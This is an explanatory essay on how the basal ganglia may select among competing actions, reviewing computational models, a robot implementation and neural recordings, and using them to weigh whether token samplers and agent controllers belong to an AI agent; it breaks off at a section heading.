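# Action selection in the basal ganglia and the question of whether samplers and controllers are part of an AI agent

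## The selection problem and the argument from the brain

An animal cannot feed, drink and flee at the same time, because these behaviours use the same body, so something has to select between them. In many neuroscience models, the basal ganglia do this. They are a group of linked structures beneath the cortex (the striatum, globus pallidus, subthalamic nucleus and substantia nigra) that form loops with the cortex and send signals down to the brainstem. The basal ganglia are part of the animal whether or not these models are correct.

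AI agents built on language models also have components that let one option through and drop the rest. Two examples are the token sampler, which picks the next word or piece of a word, and the orchestration controller, the program that runs the model and acts on its output. It is much less clear whether these are part of the agent or equipment around it. The brain seems to offer a precedent. The basal ganglia select actions and count as part of the animal, so perhaps selectors in AI systems should count as part of the agent. The strength of this precedent depends on what selection involves in brains and in AI systems, and on what makes the basal ganglia part of the animal.

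### The selection problem

In *The Basal Ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) proposed that the basal ganglia evolved to solve a general control problem, the selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for the same limited resource. The resource is usually the muscles (or, in a robot, the wheels), though they thought that systems in the cortex might compete for memory and attention in a similar way.

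Their illustration is an imaginary animal that has only the three behaviours above and can perform only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, a single number for how strong the case for it is right now. The salience of feeding goes up when food is in sight and when energy reserves run low. The animal should eat while feeding has the highest salience, and switch to drinking when thirst becomes more pressing, when it is full, or when it keeps failing to get food. Even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt either behaviour. So the choice can't be decided by the raw strength of a stimulus. Something has to weight the options, and Redgrave and colleagues expected the weights to be partly inherited and partly learned.

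Selection in real animals is more complicated than this. People can walk and chew gum at the same time, which suggests that different muscle groups have separate competitions. If so, some higher level of control has to rule out bad combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues therefore pictured selection at several levels: a general course of action at the top, then particular actions that serve it, then patterns of muscle activity.

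### Three designs and what they cost

The simplest way to settle such conflicts is a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots this way, dividing control into layers. A higher layer can block a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but a lower layer can't do this to a higher one. This is fast, and it works for a robot with few goals. But the designer has to rank everything in advance, which gets harder with every layer. If drinking ranks above feeding, a starving animal that is slightly thirsty will drink first. Redgrave and colleagues judged that adult vertebrates select more flexibly than a pure hierarchy allows.

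In the second design, every rival inhibits every other. The most active rival suppresses the others, which weakens their inhibition of it and lets it suppress them further, until only one remains active. Selection results from the whole network rather than from a part dedicated to choosing, and it may be impossible to identify the parts responsible. The drawback is that the number of links grows quickly. Each of *n* rivals needs a link to each of the *n* − 1 others, so the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) links. Ten rivals need 90 links, and an eleventh adds 20 more.

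The third design puts a switch in the middle. Each rival has one link to the switch and one link back, for a total of 2*n*. Ten rivals need 20 links, and an eleventh adds two. Redgrave and colleagues took this comparison from earlier work by McFarland and by Snaith and Holland. The difference between the designs grows with the number of rivals. With three behaviours, as in the imaginary animal, mutual inhibition and the central switch both need six links, but with a hundred rivals, mutual inhibition needs 9,900 and the switch needs 200. Another argument for the switch is modularity. If selection happens in one place, evolution (or an engineer) can improve it without disturbing anything else, whereas in a network of mutual inhibition, a change made for some other purpose might upset the switching.

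Prescott's lecture slides, *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, reproduce the abstract of his 2007 review, which applies the wiring argument to evolutionary history. Jellyfish largely do without specialised selection mechanisms. In vertebrates, central mechanisms such as the basal ganglia may have become unavoidable because bigger brains had to limit the resources used by connections.

The wiring count is only a reason to expect a central switch in a large brain. It doesn't show that the basal ganglia are that switch, and it leaves out the wiring the switch needs to compare its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that mutual inhibition operates within the basal ganglia. If so, part of the reduction in wiring presumably comes from keeping the many links short and local.

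The important difference between the designs, when deciding what belongs to an agent, is whether they have a separate selector. One could imagine leaving a central switch outside the animal, but a network of mutual inhibition has no such component. If the basal ganglia are a central switch, they therefore make a more interesting comparison than the brain as a whole. The idea has also returned to engineering. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes a line of robots in which a simulated basal ganglia chooses among behaviours that people designed by hand.

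### What a good selector has to do

Redgrave and colleagues worked out what a selector would need before they looked for it in the anatomy. The main requirements are these:

- A common currency. Hunger and fear have to arrive in a form that allows comparison, which is the job of salience. Other things being equal, the option with the highest salience should win.
- Clean switching. A rival with a slight edge should win quickly and completely.
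- No interference from the losers. Options that remain active but have lost should not distort the movement under way (an animal that is fleeing should not also half-reach for food).
- Persistence. Eating reduces hunger, so a winner tends to undermine its own case, and an animal with two closely matched needs could end up alternating uselessly between food and water. Ethologists call this dithering. Feedback that boosts the current winner prevents it.

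The selector also needs outputs that enable the winner and disable everything else. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), a later paper on a robot version of the theory, defines persistence more exactly, as an action's ability to keep control at a lower salience than it needed to win control. It also points out that, because options are compared in a common currency, the selector can use only how salient an option is, without any information about what the option is. The paper adds that the brain may well have other ways of selecting that don't use salience.

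### Models, samplers and controllers

A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the network produces raw scores, called logits, and a standard function, softmax, converts them into probabilities. The network has then finished its work for this step, but no next token has been chosen.

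The token sampler is the code that turns the network's scores into probabilities and picks one token. The system then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this loop continues until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The sampler can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy case with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of roughly 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. A random draw would therefore pick a token other than the most probable one about one time in three.

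The sampler divides the scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, so changing the temperature changes these odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the favourite in the toy case rises to about 87 percent, although the network's scores have not changed. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes temperature as a parameter chosen from outside. Normally a developer or a user sets it.

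A model with a sampler only produces text. To get an agent that can repair a program, for example, engineers add an orchestration controller, which builds a prompt from the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes text that names a tool, such as one that runs the program's tests. The controller finds that request in the text, runs the tests, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes this loop as running until the task counts as complete. Controllers also decide which model gets which job and when to retry after a failure.

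Some controllers run an explicit competition between candidate actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one model proposes several actions and a second model picks one; the system discards the others. The second model receives the task, the history so far and the content of each candidate, but not the reasoning behind it. In the theory of the basal ganglia, selection compares only the salience of the candidates, not their content. A token sampler is closer to this because it needs only the scores.

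Engineers usually call the code around a model a harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits a series of articles by Trivedy with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" early in 2026. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same equation. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists temperature, sampling strategy and the rules for routing work between models as parts of the harness. Under these definitions, the sampler's settings and the controller are both part of the agent.

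But a definition like this is mostly a convenient way to divide up engineering work, and it isn't settled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that "harness" has no single agreed meaning. Someone who thinks the agent is really the model, and the rest its tools, can accept every engineering fact here and still reject the formula. The comparison with the brain is meant to give that person a reason to accept the formula.

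### The argument

Few people have set this argument out in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. It should not be read back into the work of Redgrave and colleagues, who were writing about vertebrates and robots and made no claim about language models. Related comparisons do exist in print. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) likens the control layer of an AI agent to the prefrontal cortex, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that such agents can place action selection outside the learned model. Neither of these is the argument from the basal ganglia, which runs roughly as follows:

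1. The basal ganglia select among proposals for action that come from elsewhere in the brain.
2. The basal ganglia are part of the agent that acts.
3. A token sampler, or an orchestration controller, plays a comparable role in an AI system: it selects among proposals that come from the model.
4. The basal ganglia are part of the agent because they play that role.

Therefore the sampler, or the controller, is part of the AI agent.

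The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. Playing the same role as a part is enough to make something a part only if the original is a part because of that role. During open-heart surgery, a machine does the work of the patient's heart. The heart is certainly part of the patient, but few people would say the machine is.

The first premise is a matter for neuroscience. Could the circuit of the basal ganglia select one of several competing actions? If it could, does it do so, or does it help carry out choices that other regions have already made?

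The third premise has to be assessed separately for the sampler and the controller. For the sampler, one issue is whether the network has in effect already determined the answer by the time it outputs the scores. If it has, a sampler that picks the top score selects only in a weak sense. For the controller, the issue is whether it has competing actions to choose between at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that "the model proposes, the harness mediates", and a controller that simply runs the one tool call it receives mediates without choosing. Learning is another issue, because an animal's saliences change with experience, while a developer may set a sampler's temperature by hand.

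That leaves the second and fourth premises, which concern membership in the agent rather than the organism. The organism is the living body as a biological unit, while the agent is whatever one credits with the actions. A liver is part of the organism, but it is at least unclear whether it is part of what decides to flee, and a company can act without being an organism. People naturally conflate the two in animals because, in a 1967 line by Ernest Barrington that Prescott quotes, living organisms "behave as wholes rather than as the sum of their constituent parts". Nobody doubts that the basal ganglia are part of the organism, but premise 2 is about the agent. Since an AI agent has no living body, the argument has to show that the basal ganglia belong to the *agent* on grounds that could also hold for software.

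"Agent" must also mean the same thing in the second premise and the conclusion. *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) gives the broad philosophical sense, an entity with the ability to act. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers generally apply much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. If premise 2 is true of agents in the stricter human sense and the conclusion is about agents in the looser sense, the conclusion does not follow.

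Redgrave and colleagues denied that the basal ganglia do all of the brain's selecting. They thought it likely that selection goes on throughout the brain, much of it without a dedicated selector, and argued that a central device is useful where the competing systems lie far apart. So even if they are right about the basal ganglia, a system with a selector may also make choices elsewhere. The same could be true of a language model, whose network may do a good deal of selecting before the sampler receives any scores.

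## How the basal ganglia could choose between actions

### One request through the circuit

The circuit is easiest to follow for eye movements, because the basal ganglia act almost directly on the structure that drives them. Suppose a monkey is looking straight ahead when a spot of light appears to its left. In the frontal eye field, a region of cortex involved in directing gaze, neurons that promote leftward eye movements begin to fire faster. Their signals reach the striatum, the largest of the basal ganglia and their main input structure. Houk (2007), in *Models of basal ganglia*, puts the number of different cortical inputs to a single striatal neuron at nearly 20,000. The neuron stays silent unless many of them are active together, so weak signals tend to go no further.

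The striatal neurons that do fire inhibit neurons in the output nuclei, which are the pars reticulata of the substantia nigra and the internal segment of the globus pallidus. These output neurons fire constantly, at about 60 spikes a second in primates (Humphries and Gurney, 2021, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*), and every spike inhibits whatever they connect to. For example, the output neurons for looking left inhibit one spot in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls rapid eye movements. This normally keeps the spot quiet, even when it receives excitation from elsewhere. When the striatum silences these output neurons, the inhibition stops and the eyes can move left.

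This is disinhibition, which releases a target by switching off a signal that was holding it back. It permits a movement but doesn't produce one. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* contrasts it with a direct excitatory connection, which would cause the movement. If nothing is exciting the colliculus, removing the inhibition has little effect. The circuit therefore fits the first premise of the argument from the brain, that the proposals come from elsewhere and the basal ganglia let some of them through.

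Limb movements take a longer route through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain that sends signals back to the cortex. The output nuclei also inhibit the thalamus. In Houk's account, when thalamic neurons are released from this inhibition, they and a small cluster of cortical neurons start exciting each other, and this self-sustaining activity amounts to the selection of the action.

### Holding the rivals back

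A second population of striatal neurons has the opposite effect. They inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which itself inhibits the output nuclei. When these striatal neurons fire, the output nuclei therefore become more active and inhibit their targets more. The net effect of each route depends on its number of inhibitory links. The direct route, from striatum to output nuclei to thalamus, has two, which cancel out. The indirect route, which also passes through the external globus pallidus, has three, so it inhibits the thalamus. The online textbook chapter *Basal ganglia*, from Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, compares the direct route to a green traffic light and the indirect route to a red one.

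The subthalamic nucleus can hold back many actions at once. It is tiny, but Humphries and Gurney describe it as the only source of excitation inside the basal ganglia. It receives signals directly from the cortex, bypassing the striatum, and sends its own signals widely across the output nuclei. A burst of activity in the subthalamic nucleus makes output neurons for many different actions fire more, which suppresses all of those actions. In Frank's 2006 "hold your horses" model, the subthalamic nucleus stays active while the cortex is sending it ambiguous signals, which delays the response until the conflict has had time to clear.

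Eye movements show both kinds of control. *Modeling Saccadic Action Selection* distinguishes a gate that opens for one location from a global hold, which it likens to a parking brake. It cites recordings of neurons in the external globus pallidus and the substantia nigra that pause before eye movements in any direction. Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found that neurons in the monkey's substantia nigra fire less when they facilitate a movement and more when they suppress one. They also report causal evidence that excitatory inputs to these neurons produce the suppression. This is roughly what the circuit diagram predicts, but disinhibition looks less simple in other experiments that bear on whether the basal ganglia make the choice.

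### The 2001 model

Besides a gate and a brake, selecting an action requires a way to compare the requests. The wiring diagrams of the 1990s didn't explain how the basal ganglia might do this, or how they might switch from one action to another. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave proposed an answer in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Because salience is a single number, they could treat action selection as signal selection. A large input for one action should produce a small output for that action, and therefore little inhibition, while the outputs for competing actions should stay large.

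In the model, every action has its own channel, a group of neurons in each nucleus. Two pathways connect the nuclei. The selection pathway combines private inhibition with shared excitation. The striatum inhibits the output neurons of its own channel only, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons of every channel. In the version that the group later put into a robot, the net input to the output neurons of channel *i* is

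0.9 × (subthalamic activity, summed over all channels) − (direct striatal activity in channel *i*) − 0.3 × (external pallidal activity in channel *i*)

The first term is the same for every channel, so it doesn't favour any of them. It sets the level each channel has to overcome. The second term separates the channels, and the most salient action, which has the strongest striatal signal, normally ends up with the lowest output.

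The same arrangement explains how an animal switches between actions. Suppose an animal is feeding and a predator appears. The salience of fleeing jumps, which drives the subthalamic nucleus harder and raises the shared excitation in every channel. This raises the output for feeding again and cancels its selection. The channel for fleeing gets the same extra excitation, but a burst of striatal inhibition outweighs it. The new input therefore stops feeding and starts fleeing without a separate mechanism for stopping.

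Shared excitation grows with the number of competitors, so with enough of them, no striatal signal would be strong enough to silence its channel. The control pathway counters this with a feedback loop. The subthalamic nucleus excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return, so the harder the inputs drive the subthalamic nucleus, the more the loop restrains it. Humphries and Gurney claim that this feedback keeps selection possible however many actions compete. In this account, the external globus pallidus mostly regulates the comparison between actions, whereas in the traditional picture it is part of the route that suppresses unwanted ones.

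Some of the model's anatomy is now out of date. It treats the external globus pallidus as one population of neurons, but that region contains at least two, one of which sends inhibition back to the striatum. Later versions of the model include this feedback. Humphries and Gurney concede that the original was flawed from the start but defend it as useful. Gurney helped to build the model, so their judgment is hardly neutral, but other groups have also used versions of it. Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that Eliasmith and colleagues built to perform cognitive tasks, uses a version of the model to select its actions in every task.

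### The model in a robot

Controlling a body is harder than selecting signals in a simulation. To test whether the circuit could do it, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, connected the circuit to a wheeled robot six centimetres across with a small gripper. They modelled the task on the behaviour of hungry rats, which keep close to the walls when first put in an unfamiliar arena and later carry food to a corner to eat it. The robot's arena was 55 centimetres square, with small cylinders as food and lit corners as nests. Its five behaviours were looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall and putting a cylinder down. A "fear" variable fell with time in the arena, and a "hunger" variable rose until the robot delivered a cylinder.

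All five behaviours computed motor commands continuously, and the model of the basal ganglia controlled how much of each command got through. A channel's gate was shut when its output was at the resting level, let half the command through when the output was at half that level, and was fully open when the output was zero. When two gates were open at once, the robot added their commands together and tried to carry out both behaviours. A selection counted as clean if one gate was at least 95 percent open and the others were all less than 5 percent open.

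Over five runs of five minutes each, the robot went through about 10,000 competitions. Of these, 84.4 percent ended in clean selection and 9.7 percent in partial selection, where the robot acted but more weakly. In the other 5.9 percent no behaviour won and the robot stood still, sometimes because both hunger and fear were low, when standing still is reasonable. It never carried out one behaviour fully while another was partly active. In a typical run the robot found a wall within three seconds and followed it for most of the first minute. It then looked for a cylinder, picked one up, carried it to a nest and dropped it. This order came from saliences that changed as the robot moved and its drives rose and fell, not from a programmed sequence.

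In 10.1 percent of the competitions, a behaviour won even though another had higher salience. The loop through the thalamus causes this by strengthening whichever behaviour is currently winning, so the model can stay with that behaviour when a selector that always took the highest salience would switch. Prescott and colleagues cite an earlier robot survival task by Girard and colleagues, in which a version of the model selected better than this kind of winner-takes-all rule.

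In a second set of runs, the researchers added 0.4 to every salience, and the model failed. The ranking was unchanged, so a winner-takes-all rule would have behaved exactly as before, but the robot did not complete a single foraging sequence in five runs. It repeatedly approached a cylinder, backed up to make room for its gripper, then drove forward again without grasping it. Normally, an extra boost called a "busy signal" keeps the pick-up behaviour's salience high while the robot is too far back to sense the cylinder. With every salience raised, looking for a cylinder was partly selected as well, which weakened the feedback from the thalamus that kept the pick-up behaviour's internal clock running. When the clock stopped, so did the busy signal, and the robot went back to looking. Even in normal runs, several moderately active channels could make it hard for any of them to win, so the control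 pathway's protection against crowding is less complete than Humphries and Gurney suggest.

How much credit does the circuit deserve for the good runs? Prescott and colleagues set the formulas for salience by hand, and adjusted them while watching the robot until it switched appropriately. The salience of looking for a cylinder, for instance, was

0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × (cylinder nearby) − 0.12 × (object in gripper)

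where the last two variables are +1 for yes and −1 for no. A hungry robot with no fear, no cylinder in range and an empty gripper gets 0.69. Once it is holding a cylinder this falls to 0.45, which makes room for the behaviours that carry the cylinder home. A good deal of the robot's sense is in formulas like this one, outside the basal ganglia. What the experiment shows is that the circuit can turn well-judged saliences into orderly behaviour. It doesn't show that the circuit can do the judging.

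### When to stop waiting

At each step, the robot settled the competition immediately, using whatever saliences it had. Animals often have to decide from noisy evidence that arrives gradually, and deciding too early is as bad as deciding too late. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of drifting dots and then looks in the direction it judges most of them are moving. Neurons in visual cortex respond to the motion, but at any moment the most active group may favour the wrong direction. In areas that help control gaze, activity climbs gradually, as if those neurons were adding up the evidence.

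Adding up the evidence for each action doesn't determine when to act. The simplest rule is a race, in which the first total to reach a fixed level wins, however close the others are. Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, argued that the basal ganglia use a better rule from statistics, the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test. It continually computes the probability that each option is the best supported, given the evidence so far, and chooses one when its probability is high enough. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, no other rule with the same error rate decides faster on average.

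If yᵢ is the salience of action *i*, here its accumulated evidence times a constant, the logarithm of its probability is

Lᵢ = yᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(yₖ)

where the sum runs over all the actions, including *i* itself. (Taking the exponential of Lᵢ gives the softmax function that a language model applies to its scores.) The circuit releases action *i* once Lᵢ passes a threshold. The first term on its own would be a race. The second is the same for every action and grows when several of them have high salience, so it measures conflict, and more conflict means that the leader needs more support before it can go ahead.

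An example with three actions and a probability threshold of 0.9 shows the effect. The numbers are illustrative and leave out noise, so each step adds the same evidence.

| Step | Saliences | Probability of the leader | Output for the leader | Outputs for the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.46, 1.96 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 2.17, 3.17 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 3.06, 4.56 |

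The circuit releases no action at the first two steps and releases the leading action at the third. The last two columns give −Lᵢ, which Bogacz and Gurney proposed as the signal from the output nuclei because a log probability is never above zero and neurons can't fire at negative rates. The circuit releases an action when the output for that action falls below about 0.105, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. This is disinhibition again, and as the output for the leading action falls, the outputs for the other actions rise.

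Suppose the second action has nearly as much support, so that the saliences start at 2, 1.9 and 0.5. After three steps the leader's total is still 6, and a race with its finishing line at 6 would release it at the same moment as before. But its probability is only 0.57, so with the same threshold of 0.9, the circuit would wait until the 22nd step.

Bogacz and Gurney assigned each part of the formula to a place in the brain. The cortex accumulates the evidence and supplies the saliences. The striatal neurons of the direct route turn each salience into inhibition, which gives −yᵢ. The subthalamic nucleus and the external globus pallidus together produce the conflict term. For that they need particular responses to their inputs. Write *T* for the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus, and suppose that its neurons in channel *i* fire at a rate of exp(yᵢ − G), where *G* is the inhibition from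 the globus pallidus. Suppose also that G = T − ln T. Substituting one into the other gives a firing rate of T × exp(−T) × exp(yᵢ). Adding up the channels gives T = T × exp(−T) × Σₖ exp(yₖ), and after cancelling *T* and rearranging,

T = ln Σₖ exp(yₖ)

which is the conflict term.

The derivation predicts that subthalamic neurons increase their firing exponentially as their input grows, which is a risky prediction because most neurons don't. Bogacz and Gurney checked it against two published sets of recordings in which experimenters had injected current into these neurons, and an exponential curve fitted well for firing rates below 135 spikes a second. For the globus pallidus, the derivation predicts a nearly straight line when there are many actions, and earlier recordings roughly agreed. These results are the best evidence for the theory, since Bogacz and Gurney hadn't used them to build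 it. But they concern how individual cells respond to current, and a circuit could have cells like these and still compute something else.

In simulations with errors held at 1 percent, the test was faster than a race model and a well-known model in which cortical neurons inhibit each other. The advantage was largest with many alternatives. Even a simplified version with an exactly linear globus pallidus took 607 milliseconds to choose among ten actions, compared with 628 milliseconds for mutual inhibition and 676 for the race model, and tuning reduced this version's time to 545. Decision time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, as it does in people.

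Under the formula, adding the same amount to every salience changes nothing, because the extra amount appears in both terms and cancels. Bogacz and Gurney used this to show that the cortex could run its own competition, in which every channel receives the same inhibition, without affecting the final decision. The robot did not have this property, since it broke down when all its saliences rose by 0.4. The 2001 and 2007 models share their wiring, but in the robot version each neuron's output is linear in its input between a minimum and a maximum, so that version only approximates the later formula, and does so badly at high saliences.

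The 2007 account covers well-practised tasks, where the animal already knows which action goes with each situation. It also gives every action a separate channel, which is awkward for movements that vary continuously. Bogacz and Gurney asked whether moving a hand 10 centimetres and moving it 15 count as different actions. If they do, the model would need an unlimited number of channels. They suggested that each channel might hold a graded code for the details, but did not extend the mathematics to include such a code.

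The model in the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience chapter offers a rival explanation of why close decisions take longer. It attributes the delay to feedback from the external globus pallidus to the striatum, and its subthalamic nucleus fires a burst and then falls silent for a while. The formula requires sustained subthalamic activity that tracks the level of conflict. Recordings could in principle distinguish between the two explanations, although the chapter says that different subthalamic neurons may show the two patterns.

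### From movements to thoughts

The basal ganglia form loops with the regions that control movement and with prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* stresses how similar the anatomy of these loops is. If one loop can let a movement through, a similar loop might let information into working memory, which keeps things in mind for a few seconds. Working memory also needs selection, because it can't hold much and has to take in what matters while shutting out distractions.

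Frank and colleagues built a model on this idea in *Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory* (2001). In their account, the basal ganglia "release the brakes" on motor plans in the frontal cortex and do something comparable for memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit* describes a recent descendant of this model, which divides prefrontal cortex into stripes that can each store an item. When a coloured shape appears, the upper layers of every stripe briefly register the colour. Each stripe has its own "Go" and "NoGo" units in the striatum, which correspond to the direct and indirect routes. If a stripe's Go activity outweighs its NoGo activity, the thalamus becomes active and excites the cortex. The deeper layers of that stripe then hold the colour after the shape has gone, while the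 colour fades in the other stripes.

In later versions, a second gate controls which stored items influence behaviour. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* treats both gates, and the gating of movements, as the same basic operation, trained by dopamine signals. The training matters for the theory because a gate that lets in only what is relevant seems to need someone who knows what is relevant. O'Reilly and Frank took up this problem in *Making working memory work* (2006), complaining that explanations of executive control often amount to a homunculus, a little person in the head who makes the decisions. Their model is supposed to replace the homunculus with learning.

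Evidence from people is mixed. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* used a powerful scanner to look for signs of the gate. The basal ganglia were active while participants kept updating their memory over several trials in a row, which supports a role in working memory, although an earlier study had found no activity beneath the cortex during repeated updating. But the new study found no activity in the striatum at the moment when the gate should open, whereas the earlier study had. According to the new paper, the basal ganglia activity might reflect attention rather than gating.

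Gating also differs somewhat from choosing. Houk points out that the working-memory models simulate Go or NoGo decisions rather than a choice between several possible actions. Each stripe's gate weighs storing something against not storing it, and several gates can open at once. In the 2001 and 2007 models, an action's chance of being selected depends directly on how salient its rivals are. Only those models describe a full selector, meaning a mechanism that settles which of several competing proposals takes effect. Bogacz and Gurney were interested in whether their formula also applied to working memory, but left the question open.

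## Evidence on whether the basal ganglia make the choice

The models show that a circuit wired like the basal ganglia could settle a competition between actions, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether the real circuit does so. If the basal ganglia make the choice, their output should distinguish between the options before commitment, the moment after which the animal is carrying out one option and has dropped the others. Interfering with that output should also change which action the animal performs, not only how fast it performs it.

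### Switching the pathways on and off

Much of the evidence for selection comes from optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off. In mice, activating the striatal neurons of the direct route lowers firing in the pars reticulata of the substantia nigra, and activating those of the indirect route raises it. Magnusson and Leventhal (2021), in *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”*, report that stimulating the indirect route suppressed movement, while stimulating the direct route restored walking in mice with the dopamine loss of Parkinson's disease. Destroying indirect-route neurons makes animals move more, which *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* attributes to a possible failure to hold back competing actions.

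These results show that the circuit can turn movement up or down. A selector must also favour one movement at the expense of another, and some experiments on licking come closer to showing this. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, describes how silencing the nigra's connections to the motor thalamus biased licking towards the opposite side, while activating them stopped licking.

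The best recent support for selection comes from recordings of single neurons. In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) recorded 646 neurons in the substantia nigra of 17 mice as the mice reached through a slit for a food pellet, grasped it, pulled it back and handled it. Across nine time windows in this sequence, 72 percent of the neurons fired less than usual in at least one window, and 88 percent fired more in at least one. Most did both, firing less during some movements and more during others.

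The pauses followed the movements closely. Neurons that paused for reaching paused for longer when a reach took longer, and they paused twice when a mouse reached twice in quick succession. When a mouse gave up before getting to the pellet, some neurons that usually paused as the paw started back didn't pause. Falasconi and colleagues also used optogenetics while recording from a brainstem region that controls the forelimb and receives signals from the nigra. They concluded that pauses release particular movements there and that increases in firing suppress others.

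This is close to what a selector with a channel for each action would need. However, the mice were performing a learned sequence and did not have to choose between competing goals. The activity of the output neurons clearly distinguishes the movement in progress from others, but the decision to make that movement could have come from somewhere else.

### Why both pathways are active at once

In the simplest version of the circuit, the direct route should be active when an action starts and the indirect route should be quiet. Cui and colleagues measured both during a key press and found them active together, typically starting up to half a second before the movement. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, some researchers took this result as a challenge to the traditional circuit and others as confirmation of a better version.

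In the better account of the two pathways, the direct pathway promotes the chosen action while the indirect pathway inhibits its rivals. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action* contrasts this with the older "Go/No-go" theory, in which the two pathways simply oppose each other. If the newer theory is right, selection requires both pathways to be active together.

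*The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* offers a different explanation. A single nerve ending from the cortex can contact striatal neurons of both types, so both should respond to the same action. The balance between them would then reflect the case for and against that action in the current situation. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* similarly treats the two routes as votes for and against an action, which motor centres in the midbrain and spinal cord may add up. An action could then win despite many "No" votes if it received enough "Go" votes.

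Measuring the total activity of each pathway can't settle this, because the total would rise whether the indirect neurons were opposing the chosen action or its rivals. Longer sequences are a little more informative. In one task, mice learned to press a lever four times with increasing speed. According to *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors in the striatal direct*, both direct and indirect neurons were active at the start and end of the sequence. In between, some direct neurons stayed active while some indirect neurons were inhibited. So the two types are active together mainly when the animal changes what it is doing. This is equally consistent with a role in selecting the next action or in timing the change.

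### Evidence in the cortex, urgency in the globus pallidus

To separate a choice from its timing, experimenters need a task in which the animal deliberates for a while as the reasons for each option change. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) used such a task with two monkeys in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*. Fifteen markers started in a central circle on a screen, and every 200 milliseconds one jumped to a target on the left or right. The monkey had to move a cursor to the target that would end up with the most markers. Guessing early made the remaining markers jump faster, which saved time but risked an error. In some trials the first few markers favoured the wrong target.

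Earlier work by the same group had explained behaviour in this task by combining the current evidence for each target with urgency, a signal that grows with time and hastens the decision without favouring either target. The animal commits to a target when the evidence for it multiplied by urgency reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, evidence of 0.5 is enough once urgency reaches 2, while evidence of 0.25 requires an urgency of 4.

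Thura and colleagues recorded 736 neurons: 356 in dorsal premotor cortex, 211 in primary motor cortex, 62 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 51 in the external segment of the globus pallidus, and 56 in its internal segment. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces the activity of many neurons to a few shared patterns. Four patterns explained about 80 percent of the variation. The largest marked the transition to commitment, the second followed the evidence, and the other two reflected urgency. The second pattern had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual evidence before commitment, although the analysis used only averages for left and right choices in slow and fast blocks.

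Prefrontal activity followed the evidence and showed almost no effect of passing time. In both segments of the globus pallidus, activity reflected urgency but was unrelated to the evidence until the monkey had decided. Premotor and motor cortex showed all four patterns. Thura and colleagues therefore suggest that the prefrontal cortex supplies the evidence and the basal ganglia supply the urgency, while premotor and motor cortex combine the two and run the competition. In their view, the globus pallidus helps the monkey commit to a choice but does not determine which choice it makes.

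This is a problem for Bogacz and Gurney's theory in particular. In their formula, the outputs for the leading action and its rivals move apart while the evidence is still coming in, so activity in the internal globus pallidus should have followed the markers from the first few jumps, but it didn't.

The result is limited because only 56 of the neurons were in an output nucleus (the external segment mainly acts on other parts of the basal ganglia) and none were in the striatum or the nigra. The small sample probably doesn't explain the difference, which remained when Thura and colleagues compared equal numbers of cells from each region. But recordings show which signals are present, not what would happen without them. In a commentary on the study, *Turning decisions into actions*, Gail (2022) questions a different conclusion of the study, that choosing and moving belong to one integrated system.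 Because the animal has to deliberate first and act afterwards, the task can't easily rule out two separate stages. That objection doesn't affect the finding about where the evidence appears.

### A ranking in the output

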